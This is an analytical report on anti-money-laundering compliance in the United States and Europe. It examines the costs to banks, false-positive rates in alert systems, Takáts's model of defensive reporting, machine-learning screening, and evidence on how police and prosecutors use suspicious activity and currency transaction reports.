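Small banks spread fixed costs over fewer customers. In 2018, for example, FinCEN sent banks 28 lists of people under investigation and required them to search their records for each name. Most banks in the GAO study used software and needed an hour or less per list. One credit union with seven employees searched by hand, which took about eight hours per list and made up almost a third of its compliance costs. Two community banks each checked the records of 5,000 or more wire transfers by hand, while two of the largest banks processed over a million with very little staff time.

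Surveys also find that smaller firms spend proportionally more on compliance. An earlier LexisNexis survey of American firms, described in A-Team Insight's *AML Compliance Costs US Firms $25.3 billion a Year*, found costs of up to 0.83 per cent of assets at smaller firms and up to 0.08 per cent at larger ones. That gap is wider than the one the GAO found, but the survey measured costs against assets, while the GAO measured them against operating expenses.

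The burden depends partly on how many business accounts an institution opens, not just on its size. One small credit union spent less than $100 implementing the 2018 beneficial ownership rule because it opened only one business account that year. A very large bank that opened more than 36,000 spent $3.7 million and trained about 4,000 employees.

### Customers whom banks turn away

Ten of the 11 banks the GAO studied charged no fee for AML compliance. The other, a credit union, charged cheque cashers and similar businesses a monthly fee for monitoring them. Customers still pay indirectly, since some of the banks consider general overheads when setting their fees and interest rates.

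All but the largest bank also saved money by not offering certain services. At least six refused accounts to money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, and five did not offer online banking or online account opening, partly to avoid the compliance work. One small bank decided not to open a branch near a university because monitoring its many international students would have cost too much.

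A bank can have good commercial reasons to close customers' accounts even if it thinks the customers are honest. Suppose a money transmitter's account earns the bank $1,000 a year and the bank must spend $3,000 a year to monitor it. The bank loses $2,000 a year whether or not the transmitter has done anything wrong. The IEA makes this argument about Britain, where banks drop whole groups of customers because finding out which of them are criminals would cost more than their business is worth.

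None of the published totals includes what these customers lose. Refusing an account even lowers the measured cost, because the bank doesn't have to monitor it. ECAEF's *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing* also describes honest investments that firms change or abandon because of the rules, a loss the think tank considers nearly impossible to quantify.

Customers may at least get better explanations. In September 2026, US regulators clarified that a bank may tell a customer that it closed or restricted an account over suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal whether it filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). The clarification changed no existing rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

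### Pol's ratio of a hundred to one

In a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, Pol compares compliance costs of more than $300 billion a year with the $3 billion recovered, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Adding $8 billion a year in penalties on businesses would raise the ratio only to about 103 to 1.

Both inputs favour a high ratio. Pol's cost figure is larger than any of the LexisNexis totals, though it covers other businesses as well as financial firms. His recovery figure is too low, since American forfeitures alone were about $4.5 billion in 2014. Adding Europol's €1.2 billion for the EU gives roughly $6 billion, with the rest of the world still missing. The ratio then changes as follows:

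| Compliance cost | Money recovered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion (Pol) | $3 billion (Pol) | 100 |
| $206 billion (LexisNexis, 2023) | $3 billion | 69 |
| $300 billion | $6 billion (United States and EU) | 50 |
| $206 billion | $6 billion | 34 |
| $151 billion (the 2023 total without identity and fraud checks, at British shares) | $6 billion | 25 |
| $35 billion (United States only, 2020) | $4.5 billion (United States only, 2014) | 8 |

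The American ratio is the most striking because it is less than a tenth of Pol's even though it uses LexisNexis's own cost figure. Europe accounts for much of the worldwide ratio, because the survey costs are highest and least believable there and authorities confiscate less than in the United States. The years in the last row don't match, but recoveries would have to be several times higher to equal costs.

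Counting money returned to victims in the seizure figures would lower the ratio of bank spending to money recovered, while leaving out money that police seized without a bank's help would raise it. "More than a hundred" is therefore too precise. It is much safer to say that banks spend several times what the authorities recover, and perhaps tens of times. Whether the system is worth the money also depends on its other aims, which the ratio leaves out.

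### The American changes of 2026

US officials spent much of 2026 trying to reduce these costs. Only one of the four main rule changes was final by late November, and it mostly helps companies other than banks.

In April, FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed new rules for AML programmes, with comments due by 9 June, according to LexBlog. The Federal Reserve followed with a matching proposal in July, and neither proposal is final. Banks would put more of their effort into high-risk customers, and the Federal Reserve would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical ones, Morrison Foerster reports. Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) finds that the minimum elements of a programme would stay substantially the same, although the rule would now explicitly require the risk assessments that examiners already expected. Any savings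 would therefore depend on whether examiners become more lenient and whether banks trust them enough to cut back.

The final rule ending ownership reporting by American companies took effect on 14 August 2026, but in practice companies had not had to report since an interim rule in March 2025. The saving goes to those companies, not the banks.

The November proposal would help banks directly. Under the old rule, a bank had to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opened another account. FinCEN suspended this requirement in February 2026 and now proposes to abolish it. Banks would check owners when a company opens its first account, and again only if they doubt the information or their own risk procedures require it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) says the repeated checks add little value and inconvenience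 customers a lot. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

FinCEN expects the change to lower costs overall but published no dollar estimate. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026) explains how the agency estimated the number of business accounts opened each year. It multiplied 14,554 institutions by an assumed 1.5 accounts a day and 250 working days to get about 5.46 million. That figure overstates the number of checks the rule would save, because it includes first accounts, which would still be checked. FinCEN admitted that it had little data on repeat accounts. The assumption of 1.5 a day is also rough, since the GAO's sample included a credit union that opened one business account in a year and a bank that opened well over a hundred each working day.

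Banks may spend some of the saving on new work. The same proposal would stop them from accepting an individual taxpayer number instead of a Social Security number when they identify owners. It would also confirm that they may ask about immigration status and work authorisation where other risks justify it. WilmerHale warns that Congress, the states or a later administration may scrutinise banks' reasons for asking. FDIC chairman Travis Hill, whose agency supervises many of the banks affected, welcomed the proposal as a way to let banks concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026).

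PwC's *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of institutions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, found that a third expect their compliance costs to rise by 10 to 30 per cent in the coming years. Only a third of those in the EU expect to be ready for its new AML rules by July 2027.

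## False alarms in screening and monitoring

Most alerts that bank employees review lead to no report. An alert about a customer who has done nothing wrong is called a false positive.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of wrongdoers whom the system flags. Suppose a bank has 50 launderers among its customers and flags ten people, two of whom are launderers. Its precision is 20 per cent and its recall is 4 per cent. Low precision wastes employees' time and troubles innocent customers, while low recall lets criminals through. A bank could reach perfect recall by flagging every customer, but its precision would be very low. Nearly all published figures on AML alerts concern precision, because measuring recall requires knowing how many launderers nobody caught.

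### Matching names and spotting patterns

Sanctions screening and transaction monitoring produce false alarms for different reasons. People spell and abbreviate names in many ways, so screening software has to accept near matches to the names on a sanctions list, which is called fuzzy matching. One common method counts the letters that need to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into another.

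*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) gives examples that show why counting character changes is an unreliable way to match names. Changing one letter turns "NPC International" into "NVC International", a different company, while it takes a dozen changes to get "N.P.C. Int'l", which is the same company. A bank that relied on this count alone could catch the abbreviation only by flagging the other company too. An employee can usually tell whether a match is real, because the sanctions list also gives addresses and aliases.

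Transaction monitoring software has no list to check transactions against, so it applies rules describing what laundering is thought to look like, such as structuring, unusually large transfers or a sudden change in how a customer uses an account. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, a study for the SWIFT Institute, argues that the root of the problem is that banks don't know what laundering looks like in their data, even though they know their customers.

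If a bank flags every account that receives more than 50,000 dollars and pays most of it out within a day, it will catch Cole, but also many people who have just sold one house and bought another. Flagging only new companies that send the money abroad will spare the house buyers but miss a launderer who uses an old company. The bank also sees only its own accounts, so it can't follow Cole's 45,000 dollars once the wire reaches another bank.

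Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60 per cent of the cases that employees who deal with customers raise lead to a report, compared with 2 to 10 per cent of software alerts.

### Why rare crimes produce false alarms

Even a good test raises mostly false alarms if few customers are criminals. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank has a million customers and 100 of them are launderers. Its software flags 90 per cent of the launderers and 1 per cent of everyone else. That is 90 launderers and 9,999 innocent customers, so only about 0.9 per cent of the flagged customers are launderers.

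In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of customers who are launderers), *r* is recall and *f* is the share of innocent customers flagged, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table varies the base rate and the false-flag rate. All the numbers are illustrative, and recall is 90 per cent throughout.

| Launderers per million customers | Innocent customers flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
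|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

Catching more launderers barely raises precision. If the software caught all 100 launderers instead of 90, precision would rise only from 0.9 to 1 per cent. To raise it much further, the bank would have to flag far fewer innocent people or search a group in which launderers are more common. The same is true of any search for rare offenders, including a search of a cloud company's customers.

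The term "false positive rate" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Statisticians use it for the share of innocent people whom a test flags (1 per cent in the main example), while the AML industry uses it for the share of alerts that are false (99.1 per cent). The review *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) compares a machine-learning model with false positives "below 3%" to rule-based systems with over 95 per cent, but does not specify whether both figures are shares of alerts. If the 3 per cent is a share of innocent customers, the bank in the example would get about 30,000 false alerts, and 99.7 per cent of its alerts would be false.

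### Where the 95 per cent comes from

The claim that 90 to 95 per cent of monitoring alerts are false comes mostly from consultancies that advise banks on compliance. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post by Furst on a software vendor's website, credits it to PwC. The source is probably a 2010 PwC paper that Redhead cites alongside publications by EY, Bain and McKinsey. Redhead puts the overall range at 70 to 95 per cent, and his interviewees most often said 80 to 90 per cent.

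Oliver Wyman's *Cleaning up money laundering* states that fewer than one in ten warnings leads to a SAR and that an estimated 90 to 95 per cent or more are false positives. It adds that the industry had to investigate 50 to 90 million warnings in a year when it filed 4.7 million SARs. Dividing 4.7 million by 10 and by 5 per cent gives roughly the same range, so the number of warnings seems to have been calculated from the percentage and isn't independent evidence for it. McKinsey's *The investigator centered approach to financial crime* puts the share of false positives at more than 90 per cent for most banks.

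The most detailed figures come from EY's (2018) survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. On average, 14 per cent of alerts led to a SAR in retail banking, 6 per cent in corporate banking, 1 per cent in wealth management and 0.2 per cent in financial markets. The percentages in the survey suggest that only about 19 institutions answered most questions, so the figure for each sector comes from only a few.

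EY also broke down the alerts that did not lead to a SAR. In retail banking, reviewers dismissed about 76 per cent of all alerts at the first look, and another 1 per cent came from data errors. A further 9 per cent deserved investigation but produced no SAR. The false positive rate in retail banking is 86 per cent if every alert without a SAR counts as false, and 77 per cent if the alerts that deserved investigation don't. For wealth management, the two figures are 99 and 85 per cent.

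The sources broadly agree that most alerts don't lead to a report, and EY found little improvement between 2014 and 2018. None of the sources checked whether the flagged customers were innocent.

### The survey of large American banks

The best-known US figures come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 Bank Policy Institute (BPI) survey of 19 member banks with assets from about $50 billion to over $500 billion. The banks supplied the data themselves. BPI lobbies for large US banks, and it called the AML rules "outdated and misaligned" when explaining the study's purpose.

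In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about one SAR for every 25 alerts. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many alerts proved useful, because some SARs begin with an employee's suspicion rather than an alert, and several alerts can contribute to one SAR.

The survey also found that, among banks that recorded follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4 per cent of SARs led to one. This is separate from the ratio of SARs to alerts, which is also 4 per cent. A later release by the Bank Policy Institute states that only about 4 per cent of all 640,000 SARs resulted in any follow-up, but a median across some of the banks doesn't establish the share of all SARs. Even a complete count of inquiries would miss cases where investigators read a report without contacting the bank.

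Concentrating on riskier customers did not solve the base-rate problem. The banks classed about 2.36 million customers as high risk. They filed SARs on a median of roughly 6 per cent of them, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3 per cent.

Sanctions screening found even less. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004 per cent, or one in 2.5 million, and some banks found none among their customers. The median must be a share of everything the banks screened, not of their alerts, so it shows how rare sanctioned customers are but not how often the software's alerts are correct.

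### Alerts that lead nowhere

An employee who closes an alert has looked at one bank's records, often briefly, and found an ordinary explanation plausible. This does not prove the customer innocent. The employee who reviewed Cole's account might have accepted the fake invoice as proof of a sale, and the bank would then have counted the alert as a false positive.

Banks seldom learn of such mistakes. A customer who loses money to fraud will usually tell the bank, but as one specialist told Redhead, "launderers don't leave a calling card". A bank that adjusts its software using its employees' past decisions may therefore train it to ignore real launderers.

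A SAR that leads to no case isn't necessarily a false alarm either. The police may lack time, the sum may be too small, or the evidence may be too weak for court. No one can count how many American reports turned out to be right, because federal agencies track their cases separately. The Justice Department was building a shared database of outcomes through its task forces on drugs and organised crime, but it closed the task forces in 2025. The GAO has recommended producing such data and still lists that recommendation as open.

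Alert figures also leave out laundering that the software never flagged. The Irish central bank fined Coinbase Europe €21.5 million for failing to properly monitor transactions worth €176 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Drive*. Coding errors had stopped the software from recognising special characters in crypto wallet addresses, so many transactions went unchecked. An error like this produces no false alarms and can make a system look efficient. A bank can likewise cut its false positives just by raising its alert thresholds. FinCEN has fined banks for capping alerts at a number their staff could handle, Redhead reports.

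### How fines can make reports less useful

Reporting a customer when in doubt, to avoid a fine, is called defensive reporting. The economist Előd Takáts built a formal model of it, which Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, named after the boy whose false alarms taught the village to ignore him. The model has five steps:

1. A customer makes a payment, which is probably lawful but may be laundering.
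2. The bank can pay to monitor it. If it does, it learns whether the payment looks suspicious, though appearances are sometimes wrong.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it a little.
4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not how suspicious the bank was. It then decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for an unnecessary report.

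A bank will report a payment if the fine it expects for not reporting exceeds the cost of the report. The expected fine is the chance that the payment is laundering, times the chance that the government finds out, times the size of the fine. A large enough fine makes even an innocent-looking payment worth reporting, because there is always some chance that it is laundering.

Suppose, again for illustration, that one payment in 100 is laundering, and that whether a payment looks suspicious correctly indicates whether it is laundering 90 per cent of the time. Monitoring a payment costs the bank $10 and a report costs $50. The government uncovers 1 per cent of the laundering that banks don't report. A fine below about $171,000 is too small to make monitoring worthwhile. With a fine between that and about $4.5 million, the bank reports only payments that look suspicious, and 8.3 per cent of its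 reports concern laundering. With a larger fine, it reports everything, and only 1 per cent of its reports concern laundering, which is no better than picking payments at random. If the government always chooses its best level of effort, it uncovers 67 per cent of the laundering when the bank is selective, but only 9 per cent when the bank reports everything.

Very high fines are therefore worse than no fines. The government catches no more launderers than it would without reports, but the bank pays to monitor and report.

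Takáts recommends lower fines and a temporary exemption from them for banks that report well. He also proposes that banks pay a fee for each report, since each one makes the others less informative. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, which would keep the incentive without raising the industry's costs. He concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate more, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine is enough to make banks report.

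American data from the time fit the model but don't prove it. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks filed more reports every year. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But the decline began before FinCEN imposed the first of these fines, although other penalties were already rising. Prosecutors may also have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

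An Italian study, however, shows that more reports aren't always worse ones. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared how reporting changed at banks that the authorities inspected and at banks that they didn't. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting before excessive pressure spoils it.

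The model also simplifies what the government receives. A real SAR describes what the bank saw, and an investigator can look up one name without reading the other reports. Extra reports do less harm when investigators use them this way than when they rely on reports to tell them whom to investigate. But fines aren't the only reason to file too many. The banks' representative Greg Baer complained to the Senate in 2018 that examiners judge large banks by quantities such as how many alerts they generate and SARs they file.

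### Whether machine learning helps

Machine learning has improved name matching in tests. Allen and Hatfield of the Federal Reserve compared large language models with fuzzy matching on 689 names and addresses of sanctioned organisations. They paired each with an exact copy, a disguised version, a similar but different entry and an unrelated one. The language models produced 92 per cent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11 per cent more true matches. The researchers could measure the share of true matches detected because they knew the right answer for every pair. But the test left out the names of individuals, and sanctioned names are far rarer in a bank's payments than in the test. The models were also more than 10,000 times slower, so Allen and Hatfield suggest using them only for uncertain cases.

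The gains in transaction monitoring are smaller and harder to verify. Vendors and compliance staff told Redhead that machine learning could cut false positives by 40 to 50 per cent. If 950 of a bank's 1,000 alerts are false, halving the false ones leaves 475 false and 50 true, so about 90 per cent are still false. Banks have also been slow to adopt machine learning. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a research review, describes replacing rules with it as still more an aspiration than a reality.

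Researchers rarely test their models on real payments. Banks keep that data confidential, as *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) points out, so most studies use simulated payments. Researchers can then measure recall, but only for the kinds of laundering that the simulation includes. The precision they find also depends on how many launderers the simulation contains. In most of the simulated patterns in *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025), for example, about 70 per cent of the accounts flagged by the best methods were laundering money, but a bank wouldn't necessarily get the same result.

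A model with high precision can also miss most of the laundering. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), which also used simulated data, a model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, a precision of 89 per cent. However, its average precision across all thresholds was below 5 per cent, which implies that the 64 correct alerts covered at most about 6 per cent of the laundering in the test.

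A bank's own decisions about which cases to report are often wrong, and models trained on them learn the mistakes. *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that employees may report innocent customers out of caution and close cases that involve real laundering. In the simulation used for *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5 per cent of criminal payments received a confirmed label. If a model flagged one of the others, the alert would look like a false alarm.

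Better evidence comes from *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026), which tested models trained on real claims from the Norwegian insurer Fremtind. These included 148 claims that Fremtind had refused to pay and reported as suspected laundering. The best model found nearly two-thirds of the reported cases by selecting 2 to 6 per cent of claims for review, whereas random selection would have found about 4 per cent. It was trained on ordinary fraud investigations as well as laundering cases, which gave it many more examples. It also beat Fremtind's existing rules, though the insurer did not disclose by how much.

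Most of the selected claims would still be legitimate. If the insurer reviewed 4 per cent of the 850,000 customers in the data and found two-thirds of the 148 cases, only about one review in 350 would find a case. The reviews could still be worthwhile, because an insurer that finds evidence of fraud can refuse to pay, while a bank usually files its report after the money has gone.

Goldar and colleagues measured recall, but only against the insurer's own reports. None of the reported cases has led to a prosecution for money laundering, according to public court records. A launderer whose claim the insurer paid without suspicion counts as an honest customer in the data, so the study can't show how many launderers the model would miss.

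## How police and prosecutors use the reports

Once a bank has sent a report to FinCEN, its value depends on what investigators do with it. People who argue about the reports call them useful in four different senses:

- An official opened the report.
- The report matched a case, meaning that it concerned someone already under investigation.
- The report started a case.
- The report was decisive, meaning that the case would have failed without it.

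In Cole's case, the detective opened the suspicious activity report (SAR) on Harbour Tile, and it matched an investigation. The report didn't start the case, because the building firm had already gone to the police, and it may not have been decisive.

### What FinCEN receives

American firms and individuals filed about 28.7 million reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

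| Type of report | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Currency transaction reports (CTRs) | 20.6 million | 21.5 million |
| SARs | 4.3 million | 4.8 million |
| Foreign bank accounts | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |
| Cash payments over $10,000 to other businesses | 431,800 | 420,400 |
| Cash and similar items crossing the border | 128,100 | 132,400 |

CTRs, which require no suspicion, make up three quarters of the total and SARs about 17 per cent.

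### Reports that someone opened

Investigators review a much larger share of SARs than of CTRs. According to the GAO, FinCEN said in December 2019 that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60 per cent of all SARs. The Bank Policy Institute reports a median of 4 per cent, but it counts only SARs that led investigators to contact the bank.

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) is the best source on CTRs. Banks and other firms filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and in that time law enforcement agencies opened 5.4 per cent through FinCEN's search portal. Some large agencies also download the data into their own systems. When the GAO included those systems, it found that in 2023 agencies opened less than 3 per cent of the 167 million. The second figure is lower because it covers a single year. The share that anyone has ever opened by any route is probably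 above 5.4 per cent, but nobody knows by how much.

Users don't always read the CTRs they open. The tax investigators' system records an access whenever an agent loads a page that includes the CTR, and the portal lets users download 5,000 reports at once. But a user can also read parts of a CTR in the list of search results without leaving a record.

Counts of searches are even less informative. FinCEN counted 63.9 million in fiscal 2025, but 61.4 million of them were inside agencies' own systems, where software can do the searching. The FBI, for example, runs an automatic search every month for people in its open cases.

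Most local police can't search the database themselves. The GAO found that fewer than 1 per cent of local agencies had direct access in 2018, and that 21 of the 50 largest police departments did not. Agencies without direct access must ask FinCEN or a state coordinator, and they need a case number to do so, which means they can use the reports only for cases they have already opened.

### The tax investigators' 94 per cent

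Defenders of the reports most often quote a figure from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. In a press release, the IRS (2026) said that these investigators used the reports in 94 per cent of their investigations in fiscal 2025.

The data sheet behind the release, IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), describes the 94 per cent as cases "searched against" the data. An agent who looks up a suspect and finds nothing still adds to it. The figure shows that agents routinely check the database, but not that they found a report. Other figures on the same sheet are more informative:

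| IRS figure for fiscal 2025 | Share | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that agents searched against the database | 94% | Agents looked, but may have found nothing |
| New investigations whose main subject had a report | 88.6% | A report matched the case |
| New investigations that originated from a report | 11.7% | A report started the case |
| Cases that would have failed without a report | No figure | A report was decisive |

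### Reports that match a case

A match rate of 88.6 per cent means little unless we know how many innocent people in similar businesses also have reports. The main subject had a currency transaction report in two thirds of the new investigations, but anyone who owns a busy restaurant or petrol station is likely to have some too. The investigation itself may have caused a few of the matches, since a bank that receives a subpoena about a customer has a reason to look at the account again and may then file a report.

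The IRS also says that 98 per cent of cases with a matching report ended in conviction, with an average sentence of 42 months. For the three years to fiscal 2024, the figures were 97.3 per cent and 37 months (IRS 2025). Neither publication gives the conviction rate for cases without a report, so the figures can't show that reports make convictions more likely. The forfeiture figure is also unclear. The IRS lists $454 million under fiscal 2023 to 2025, while FinCEN calls the same amount an average.

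The FBI's figures also count matches between cases and reports. In fiscal 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports, and courts convicted 2,795. The share of active investigations linked to a SAR or CTR ranged from 15 per cent in international terrorism to 48 per cent in organised drug crime. FinCEN does not say how many FBI cases began with a report.

The GAO's 2020 survey went to 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57 per cent replied. An estimated 72 per cent of those who worked on investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used reports in that work. Of these users, 92 per cent at least occasionally found additional information about a suspect. The survey may understate use by prosecutors, who often receive a suspect's account details without learning that they came from a SAR.

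### Reports that start a case

About one in nine new IRS investigations begins with a report. Of these, 89 per cent begin with a SAR and 9 per cent with a CTR, so about 1 per cent of all new investigations begin with a CTR. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that a slightly higher share, 13 per cent, began with any report in fiscal 2020 and 2021.

Surveys give far higher figures than the IRS does, but they count people, while the IRS counts cases. In the GAO's 2020 survey, 81 per cent of people who used reports when starting investigations had at least occasionally found one that gave them all or part of the basis for a new case. In FinCEN's survey for fiscal 2025, 86 per cent of respondents had used the data to open an investigation or examination. An agent who has opened one case from a report and 20 from other sources can truthfully say that he has used reports to open a case.

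FinCEN's survey is also unreliable. About 1,400 people completed it, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful. The GAO found that FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022 had response rates of only 2 to 10 per cent. People who value the database are probably more likely to answer.

The results of local review teams are the closest available measure of what reports produce when investigators read them to look for new cases. The IRS leads or takes part in such teams in all 94 federal court districts. According to the IRS, the teams seized assets worth $385 million between fiscal 2023 and 2025, or about $128 million a year.

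The best-known European figure dates from 2017, when Europol reported that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports further, a share that had barely changed since 2006. Further investigation could mean starting a case or adding the report to an existing one, so the figure can't be compared directly with the IRS's 11.7 per cent.

### Whether cases would have failed without a report

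No agency publishes the number of cases that depended on a report. The nearest evidence is a question in the GAO's 2020 survey, which asked users whether they could have got the same information elsewhere:

| Answer | New investigations | Ongoing investigations |
|---|---|---|
| No | 47% | 41% |
| Yes, but less efficiently | 33% | 36% |
| Yes, about as efficiently | 7% | 6% |
| Don't know | 13% | 17% |

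The answers varied between agencies. For new investigations, 63 per cent of the IRS's users said they had no other source for the information, compared with 33 per cent at the Secret Service. These are opinions about whether the information was available elsewhere, and they do not show how the reports affected outcomes, because a case can still succeed without a fact found only in a report.

Without a SAR, getting a suspect's bank records can take weeks or months. The GAO describes how an investigator may need informants or surveillance to find out where the suspect banks, and then a prosecutor's help to get a subpoena. The records may reveal accounts at other banks, each of which requires another subpoena. A SAR names the bank, which must hand over its supporting documents on request without a subpoena. That could have helped in Cole's case, where most of the money was abroad within a day,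 but only if someone had read the SAR in time.

Currency transaction reports (CTRs) are easier to replace. In the GAO's later survey, which 197 of 327 agencies answered, an estimated 91 per cent of agencies called CTRs important to their work. Yet 90 per cent could have used suspicious activity reports (SARs) instead, and 64 per cent could have done so about as efficiently.

### Why nobody counts the results

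Congress tried to fix the lack of data with a law that took effect in January 2021. It requires the Justice Department to report each year how often the filings contribute to arrests and convictions, and how long it takes before someone uses them. The GAO found that none of the agencies the department contacted provided these statistics. The department's first report mostly described in words how 12 agencies use the filings, and repeated figures FinCEN already had, including the GAO's 72 per cent.

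The department had practical reasons. Investigators may read more than 100 reports for one case, and the department's computer systems don't record which reports led to which evidence. Prosecutors rarely cite SARs in court because the law keeps them confidential. No law defines what it means to "use" a report. Officials said that working out how the reports had been used at the end of each case would cost too much.

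But agencies can count some uses of the reports. The IRS records which investigations begin with a report, and the Secret Service counted 313 investigations that used reports in 2020 and 275 in 2021. The Justice Department left both agencies' data out of its own first report because it had no procedure for following up its requests for data. Only 13 per cent of agencies track their use of currency transaction reports (CTRs), and of the 23 that explained how, two recorded anything about results.

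### The case for a large archive

Defenders of the system argue that critics misunderstand what the reports are for. Guy Ficco, who heads the IRS's criminal investigators, said that the filings become pieces of a puzzle. A bank can't know which customer will become a suspect five years later, so the government keeps millions of reports even though it will need only a few of them. The evidence fits this account better than Ficco's other claim, that the data are "often the first signal that something isn't right". By the IRS's own figures, that is true of about one investigation in nine.

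The GAO's data on CTRs allow a partial test of whether reports become useful long after filing. Agencies had opened 5.7 per cent of CTRs within three years of filing and 6.6 per cent within five. They had opened 7.6 per cent of CTRs from fiscal 2014, the only ones old enough to check, after nine years. Some CTRs clearly become useful late, but more than nine in ten were still unopened in the portal after nine years.

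A smaller archive might therefore be nearly as useful. If the CTR threshold had kept up with inflation, it would have reached about $72,880 in 2023, and firms would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer CTRs each year since 2014. The IRS objects that 46 per cent of its new investigations had a main subject with a CTR below $20,000, but many of those people would still have had a SAR or a larger CTR. Officials from the IRS, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations also told the GAO they supported exempting more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants.

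The CTR rule can be useful even when nobody opens the reports, because criminals who try to avoid it may prompt the bank to file a SAR for structuring. Banks and other firms reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year between fiscal 2019 and 2023. Some of the customers involved were surely honest people who disliked paperwork, but firms wouldn't file most of these SARs without the CTR rule.

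Defenders also point to rare but very large successes. Agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's awards in fiscal 2025. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports in these cases, or about 437 per case, and the cases produced 96 convictions and $1.1 billion in seizures. A few cases like these could justify many unread reports. But agencies chose them because they were successful, and FinCEN does not show how much of the $1.1 billion the authorities would have seized without the reports.

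### The Cato Institute's case against the reports

*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the published numbers show failure. Of an estimated 2,631 IRS investigations, 11.7 per cent began with a report, and 89.3 per cent of those began with a SAR, which gives the paper's figure of about 275. The paper compares this figure with the number of reports of every kind, but leaves out the investigations that began with CTRs and other filings. Including them gives about 308.

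The bigger problem is that these cases come from one agency. Anthony's more generous comparison assumes that reports prompted all 5,957 of the FBI's arrests, but even that number is only 0.02 per cent of the number of reports. Neither ratio measures the share of reports that were useful, however. If a typical case draws on hundreds of reports, investigators could use every report and still bring far fewer cases than there are reports.

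Whatever the ratio, Anthony's legal argument is that if reports mostly help after the police have noticed a crime, the police could get a warrant for the records instead, and banks would not have to report millions of customers in advance. A former FinCEN director recalled asking the FBI what it used the data for and learning that it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

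But an investigator has to know which bank to approach. In the United States, FinCEN already helps with this by sending banks lists of names and asking them to report any matches. In fiscal 2025 it made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and organisations, and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine for each name. This system finds accounts without storing reports on everyone who handles a lot of cash. It can't yet fully replace CTRs, because only 66 per cent of agencies told the GAO that they could have used it instead, and just 25 per cent could have done so as efficiently. Investigators may also use it only where they reasonably suspect terrorism or money laundering, and it can't alert them to someone they have never heard of.

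### How to test whether the reports matter

A proper test would compare similar cases with and without the reports. Asking investigators isn't enough, because they can't observe how a case would have gone otherwise.

FinCEN scores each law enforcement agency that applies for direct access to the database and rejects those below a minimum score. Researchers could compare the convictions and seizures of agencies that narrowly passed with those of agencies that narrowly failed. FinCEN rejected about 39 per cent of 103 applications between 2015 and 2018, so the sample would be small and researchers could detect only a large effect of direct access.

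The Treasury could run a better test by raising the CTR threshold to $20,000 in some randomly chosen regions a year before the others. If investigators in those regions solved as many cases involving cash as investigators elsewhere, the missing CTRs were probably not decisive. Withholding a random sample of SARs would be harder to defend, since one of them might concern a serious crime, but FinCEN could vary which SARs the review teams read first. All these tests would require agencies to record how each case began and ended, which most still don't do.

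## Whether banks carry out their duties

Investigators can learn little from a bank's reports if the bank never looked closely at its customers. A country can have a strict AML law that its banks ignore. A bank can have a detailed manual, trained employees and expensive software, and still open an account for Cole. Anyone can read the law, and examiners can inspect the compliance programme, but finding out whether the bank turns risky customers away requires seeing what it does when one applies.

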